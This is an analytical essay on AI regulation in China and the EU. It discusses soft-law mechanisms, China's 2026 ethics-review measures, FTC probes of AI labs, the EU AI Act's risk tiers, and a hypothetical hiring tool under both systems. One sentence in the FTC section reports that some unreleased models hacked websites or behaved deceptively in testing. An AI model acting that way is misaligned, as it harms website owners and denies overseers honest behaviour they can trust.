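The walking robot could fall into the last group if it decides by itself when to support or stop its user. The company's committee would review it, then send the case to the provincial authorities, whose experts would have 30 days to respond. The committee would make the final decision based on the experts' opinion and follow up about every six months. If the monitoring robot also chatted with its user like a companion, the company might have to meet separate rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang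 and colleagues (段, 王, 2026) present these rules, the ethics review and new standards for humanoid robots as parts of one layered system.

It is unclear how strictly officials will enforce the review. The measures set no penalties and refer violations to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company that mishandles patients' data clearly risks a penalty under those laws, but it is harder to tell what it risks by running a careless committee. The duty already applies nationally, but in May the industry ministry announced a pilot programme to work out how to carry out the reviews. The pilot starts in provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports.

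### Broken promises as deception

Hard law can also support a code that remains voluntary. Shen notes that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can treat a company's failure to keep its public commitment to an AI ethics code as an "unfair or deceptive" practice. If the robot maker advertised in America that its monitoring robot never stores video, but the robot did store it, the FTC could act on the false claim even if no law forbade storing the video.

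A current investigation shows how the FTC can use these powers on AI developers. On 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, one day after technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Some unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

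On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation is a much larger threat to the company than a bad review from a watchdog. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

The FTC's request for marketing materials and privacy policies suggests it may compare what the companies promised with what they did. But the subpoenas gather evidence before any possible lawsuit, and the FTC can also pursue unfair practices that involve no broken promise. So the investigation doesn't yet show that breaching an ethics code will lead to a penalty. A group of state attorneys general went further on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how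 safe its chatbot was.

The threat of a deception case also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can make vague commitments, which are hard to break, or delete specific ones before they become awkward, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Much depends on whom the regulator chooses to pursue. Curi writes that the administration's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny.

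### Codes as guides to interpretation

Soft rules can also affect what a binding rule means. Shen says international courts regularly use non-binding agreements to interpret treaties, and he expects AI codes to carry more weight if they are used in a similar way to apply hard law. For example, if the walking robot lets someone fall, a court could use an industry benchmark for walking robots to decide what "reasonably safe" means and whether the product met that standard. The company would then have a strong reason to meet the benchmark, even though no legislature had enacted it.

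Shen gives no case in which a court has used an AI ethics code this way. Zeng and colleagues raise a further doubt about China, saying that soft law can't serve as a basis for regulators' enforcement or judges' discretion there. The two views may be compatible, since a judge who uses a benchmark to understand a statute is still applying the statute. Shen also accepts that a code used this way is no longer purely soft law.

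### Do the mechanisms fit China?

Most of Shen's examples are American. Google's employees, Hollywood's writers and the AI Now Institute could pressure companies because the United States has a fairly free press, room for protest and groups that are independent of both companies and the state. If China lacks these, much of his list may not work there.

Shen partly anticipates the objection. He says that pressure from public opinion needs an open environment, that protest depends on the institutions and culture around a company, and that watchdogs exist only where public or corporate rules allow them. But he never asks how far China meets these conditions.

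The limited evidence suggests that China meets them only in part. Zeng and colleagues say that Chinese technology companies take too little initiative in regulating themselves because they face no outside pressure. They also describe industry associations with close ties to government and "semi-governmental" standards bodies.

Public criticism does sometimes work, though. In July 2023, sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed an industry pledge not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" prices. Members of the public questioned whether the clause was legal, and the industry association deleted it as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. But these critics could cite a statute, and they were opposing a voluntary rule rather than making companies follow one. Shen himself mentions the widespread anxiety in 2024 that Baidu's driverless taxis would take drivers' jobs. So Chinese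 consumers may well care about AI ethics, but it is less certain that they can turn their concern into pressure on companies.

The 2026 measures require authorities and organisations to set up channels for reporting ethical violations, so an engineer at the robot maker could report that the company was hiding falls. The measures don't specify how to protect that engineer from retaliation. The state's concerns also go beyond consumer safety. In its translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET says the reviews are also meant to confirm that a technology doesn't undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

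Datasheets and benchmarks should transfer to China fairly easily, because engineers can use them without a free press. Certification, public purchasing and binding review suit a strong state. Protest and independent watchdogs are much harder to transfer. Soft law in China will therefore probably depend more on the state than Shen's list of six mechanisms suggests.

### Zeng, Liang and Zhang's alternative

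Zeng and colleagues, who published in the same year as Shen, openly give the state this larger role. They argue that soft law can hardly work without hard law as its foundation, and cite a 2020 article by Shen on data governance in support. They want legislators to turn soft rules into law once they have matured, and to make ethics review a legal duty so that companies can't use ethical principles as a "talisman" against regulation.

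They also want new laws to refer to existing technical standards. China's 2021 rules on car data, for instance, count heart rhythm as biometric information, although the national standards on biometrics don't. A company that had built its products around the standards would find that the law used a different definition.

Much of the rest overlaps with Shen's list, including certification, audits and rewards for compliance. The largest difference is that Zeng and colleagues would have industry bodies and companies file their codes with regulators, who would have unlawful ones revised or abolished. This might have caught the carmakers' pricing clause before anyone signed it. But it would also slow the writing of codes and give officials more control over them, leaving less of the speed and room for experiment that Shen values in soft law. Zeng and colleagues also warn that regulators may use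 soft law to impose what amounts to hard regulation without going through the legislative process.

Their approach seems the more realistic of the two for China, and the 2026 measures follow it in making AI ethics review compulsory. But their proposal also called for companies to publish review cases and annual transparency reports. The measures require annual reports to the authorities but don't require committees to publish their decisions, so a family choosing a care robot would still have no right to read what the maker's ethics committee had said about it.

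## Precaution, innovation and risk tiers in China and the EU

Under the 2026 ethics-review measures, only some AI projects go to outside experts. A state that sorts projects this way has to decide which uses of AI are risky and how much evidence of harm it needs before restricting them. Other Chinese scholars have written about these questions. Shen proposes neither risk tiers nor a precautionary principle for AI, and has no known publication that sets out an AI statute, but some of Shen's published work is relevant to their arguments.

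According to Shen, governments wanted AI to grow, so they began with nonbinding plans, such as Germany's 2018 strategy, which mainly promoted the technology. They added binding rules for different kinds of risk as the risks became clearer. Shen cites the preamble of the EU AI Act to support keeping soft law alongside these rules. He could also have cited Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems outside the high-risk tier.

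Shen considers the Act's influence abroad (the Brussels effect) indirect in two ways. Legislators in China or the United States may draw on it but usually won't copy it, and it doesn't bind foreign companies that stay out of the EU market. But the Act also covers some foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU, so a Chinese company that had never sold anything in Europe could be covered if a client used its system's output there.

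China is also seeking international influence. It is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai, and had invited about 40 countries by July 2026, as Song Yuru (宋玉茹, 2026) reports in *竞逐规则主导权*.

### Growth first: the e-commerce precedent

Shen's fullest discussion of innovation and regulation is about online shopping. *中国における電子商取引に関する監督管理の概観* (Shen, 2018), an article in a Japanese soft-law journal, describes a government strategy that put development before supervision. China's first e-commerce sites appeared between 1997 and 1999, and for about eight years the government mostly supported them and left them alone. The State Council called for stronger supervision in 2005, but systematic rules came only around 2014 and 2015. Even then, individuals who opened a shop on a platform didn't have to register as a business, because the platform checked their identity.

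The market grew about 26% a year, from 8.1 trillion yuan in 2012 to 20.2 trillion in 2016. Shen credits this "to a certain extent" to lenient supervision. He doesn't compare it with growth in a stricter country or period, so the figures can't show how much of it would have happened anyway.

Shen acknowledges what went wrong. Products were often poor. In official tests in 2016, 68.3% of backpacks and 31% of portable power sockets failed. Some shops raised their prices before a sale and then announced a "discount" that brought them back to normal. Shen also lists counterfeits and other intellectual property infringements, unpaid tax, insecure payment systems and violations of consumers' rights. In one case, the account details of 15 to 25 million users of the payment service Alipay leaked, and people used them for online marketing.

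Shen finds six weaknesses in the regulatory system:

- **Late legislation.** Members of China's legislature proposed an e-commerce law in 2007, but the first reading of a draft came only in December 2016.
- **Overlapping agencies.** Several could claim the same problem, or all could ignore it.
- **Territorial jurisdiction.** Officials divided cases by place, while online sales crossed local and national borders.
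- **Limited capacity.** Shen compares the regulators to a few lions watching a trillion fleas.
- **Too much reliance on licences.** A pharmacy with a licence for its physical shop needed further permits to sell the same medicines online.
- **Unclear private powers.** The state made platforms police their sellers without settling what limits applied to them.

Shen's four remedies are faster legislation, cooperation between agencies, supervision shared with the platforms, and more use of information about sellers' reputations in place of heavily coercive methods. He wanted a statute to govern e-commerce, but he doubted that requiring permission in advance was the best way to control a fast-growing business. He doesn't apply this conclusion to AI, and whether it carries over depends partly on how easily the harm can be put right. A wrong diagnosis may do a patient permanent harm, unlike a bad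 backpack that a shopper can return.

### The EU's tiers

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, relies much more on duties that apply before a product reaches the market. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for:

- **Prohibited practices** include social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, reading people's emotions at work. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.
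- **High-risk systems** include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.
- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and tools that make deepfakes.
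- **Other systems**, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties.

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models because these models can be built into many different products and so cannot be classified by a single use. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the largest models have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

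Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed purposes and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone these duties until supporting standards are ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Fudan University commentary on AI governance, the EU also moved to relax its restrictions on data for training models. AI develops so fast, according to the same commentary, that a hurried law may fail to keep pace and have little effect. The proposed delay gives this concern some support, since the EU set its dates before the technical standards existed.

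Chinese writers often present the EU as the cautious extreme. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (凌斌, 马润艺, 2025), who work at Peking University like Shen, divide AI governance into three models: parental prevention in the EU, a night watchman's care in the United States, and "partner-type" regulation in China and Britain. The parental label fits the EU Act's bans and high-risk duties, but it fits the Act as a whole less well because most AI systems fall into the lowest tier. The rule for the largest models is probably the most precautionary part, since it imposes extra duties based on computing power, even without evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

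### China's separate rules

China has no equivalent list of tiers for all AI. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) describes China's approach as a series of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems, with no overarching law. Rules on recommendation algorithms came into force in March 2022, rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI in August 2023.

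Under the 2023 measures, regulation is to be both "inclusive and prudent" and graded and classified (分级分类), which means sorting activities by type and level of risk and giving each class its own duties. But the measures define no grades and leave the detailed rules to the authorities. The main distinction they draw is political as much as technical. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

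The newest rules cover human-like AI, meaning services that imitate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them as provisional measures on 10 April 2026. A University of Cologne commentary calls them the first dedicated national regulation of such services anywhere, and says Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Some young users had described relationships with AI partners that lasted for months or years. The regulators therefore acted on a specific problem that had already appeared, which supports Zhang Linghan's description.

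China is still preparing a general AI law. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Another, from China University of Political Science and Law, also grades duties by risk.

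In October 2026 Zhejiang University published a third proposal. Yi Tianyi and Shan Yuxiao (易天一, 单玉晓, 2026) report in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These problems resemble those with agencies and licences that Shen described in e-commerce eight years earlier.

Scholars still disagree about what a general law should do. At a Beijing seminar reported by Cao Jingrui (曹晶瑞, 2026) in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？*, the law dean Pan Weijiang (泮伟江) favoured building it on product liability and risk grading. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (徐伟, 张丽梅, 2024), in *人工智能立法*, want clear safety limits but warn against treating everything as a security question. They would adjust the rules to the setting in which people use a system.

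### One hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells software that reads CVs and scores each applicant out of 100, and employers interview the twenty with the highest scores. (The example is invented.)

In the EU this is a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as this one does. The company must test the software, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and register the system in an EU database. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants it is in use. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The duties start on 2 August 2026 under the 2024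 text, or by 2 December 2027 under the Commission's proposal. If the software also judged applicants' emotions from a video interview, the Act would ban that feature.

In China the same tool has no single grade, so the company has to check the rules one by one. The Personal Information Protection Law, which applies most clearly, requires an impact assessment before anyone uses personal data for automated decisions, and the decisions must be transparent and fair. An applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse one that software made alone. The right to refuse may not help much here, because a recruiter makes the final choice after the software has removed most of the candidates.

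China's 2022 algorithm rules probably apply if a public job site uses the tool to rank applicants, but the site would have to file its algorithm only if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The generative AI measures don't apply to a tool that only employers use. The company's ethics committee may need to review the project, though hiring software doesn't appear to belong to any of the three groups that also need outside expert review.

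The EU requires more of a company before it launches a hiring tool, mainly because a hiring decision can change someone's life. China's strictest AI procedures are aimed more at effects on public opinion, and China protects applicants largely through data law. Chinese applicants aren't necessarily worse off, since much depends on enforcement. But a developer can find hiring tools in the EU's list of high-risk uses within minutes, while in China it has to work out how several sets of rules fit together.

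### How much proof to wait for

Now suppose a few tests suggest the tool gives lower scores to women who took time off to raise children, but nobody knows how often this happens. Under Su Yu's four elements of precaution, the expected harm is that qualified women lose jobs, and the uncertainty is that there are only a few tests. The preventive measures could range from an independent audit to a halt in sales. The last element, proof, determines whether the authorities must show that the tool discriminates or the company must show that it doesn't.

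Su wants Chinese law to make this reversed burden of proof generally available, to authorise action under uncertainty more clearly, and to let authorities adjust their measures as evidence comes in. The last reform matters a great deal for AI because a company may fix a fault in a month, but would still be punished for it if nobody reviewed the restriction.

Huang Wenyi (黄文艺, 2024) is more worried about how prevention changes the law. In *论预防型法治*, Huang traces the precautionary principle to Swedish and German environmental policy in the late 1960s and argues that prevention has since become a form of the rule of law in its own right. Prevention has greatly expanded official powers, private duties, liability and the range of criminal offences. Huang accepts this development but wants limits on preventive powers and a fair distribution of preventive duties, so that officials don't misuse prevention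 or take it too far.

Shen agrees with Su that regulation has to deal with AI risks before anyone can be sure of them, but he gives this task to soft law. He doesn't say how much evidence should justify a restriction or who should have to prove what. Soft law avoids part of Su's problem, because a professional body needs no statutory authority to recommend an audit. But its recommendation can't stop a company from selling an AI tool, so Shen's mechanisms would be of little use if the company refused to cooperate and the harm was serious.

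Chinese courts have shifted the burden of proof a little. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on AI disputes. Cheng Zijiao (程子姣, 2026) explains in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a party refuses without good reason to produce electronic evidence it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would count against the party withholding it. This could help a rejected applicant, because the employer and the software company have all the scores. However, the rule applies only once she has sued, while Su's reversed burden of proof could apply before the tool screened anyone.

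### Grading and its limits

In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, Song Hualin (宋华琳), a law professor at Nankai University, justifies the grading of risks by appealing to proportionality, the principle that a restriction should be no heavier than its purpose requires. High-risk activities may need a licence or a ban, while filing or disclosure may be enough for low-risk ones, where self-regulation should come first. Song proposes that the legislature set a general framework and leave the detailed criteria to agencies, under procedures that make those criteria more democratic and reasonable.

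Song also sees three weaknesses in grading: the indicators may be poor, regulators may neglect whatever they have labelled low-risk, and fixed grades can conflict with cooperation between regulators and companies. The hiring tool could be an example of poor indicators. China's 2022 algorithm rules include the number of users among the grading factors, and two hundred employers would count as few users even though together they might score a million applicants.

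Wang Yi (王怡, 2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, notes the criticism that the EU's strict tiers make innovation harder for small and medium-sized firms, but also finds that China's scattered rules leave gaps in some places and overlap in others. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law whose central purpose is trust and which would still use grading. A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, objects to organising a law around a list of risks at all, arguing that this treats AI as one uniform thing. It argues that lawmakers should look instead at whether a system's abilities and intelligence suit its task.

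Shen's method is close to Song's. Shen objects to uniform binding rules because AI is too varied for them, which is also a reason to treat different uses differently, and his 2018 complaint about licences fits Song's wish to reserve them for serious risks. They differ on where soft law belongs. Song gives self-regulation priority mainly where the risk is lower, while Shen wants ethics codes to work alongside binding law throughout AI, with no exception for dangerous uses. Shen doesn't discuss which indicators should determine a risk grade.

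### How much leniency

Liu Quan defends inclusive and prudent regulation but admits that its flexibility can make it unpredictable. His remedies are mostly procedural. He wants regulators to open their decisions to outside participation, test rules through experiments and accept the consequences of stronger oversight. He also proposes a mechanism that tolerates some mistakes, by officials as well as companies, so that neither is too afraid to try something new.

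This is close to Shen's account of e-commerce. Shen also values experiment and would supervise companies more lightly if they comply well. But he makes lighter supervision depend on a company's conduct, while Liu would also give leeway to a new industry whose direction nobody can yet judge. The difference matters for a start-up, which needs leeway before it has a record of compliance.

The Supreme People's Court has also been fairly lenient, tying a company's liability to how far the company could control the harm. According to Cheng, the provider of a large model doesn't have to check every output in advance but must act once someone reports an infringement. Developers who share parts of their code for free and openly explain the risks may escape liability.

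Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, argues that China's AI rules encourage growth more than they protect the public. She warns that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but could let regulation fall so far behind the technology that accidents, or even disasters, follow. Her warning applies most strongly where the first serious failure does lasting damage, because a provider that acts only after a complaint will act too late. It applies less to the hiring tool, where an early complaint could at least protect later applicants.

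Shen doesn't address her argument about AI. His e-commerce article has evidence for both sides. He credits leniency with some of the industry's growth, but he also describes fraud, unsafe products and leaks that spread while the law lagged behind. He doesn't say how long regulators should wait before acting on AI, either in this article or in his 2020 essay on the slow response in Wuhan.
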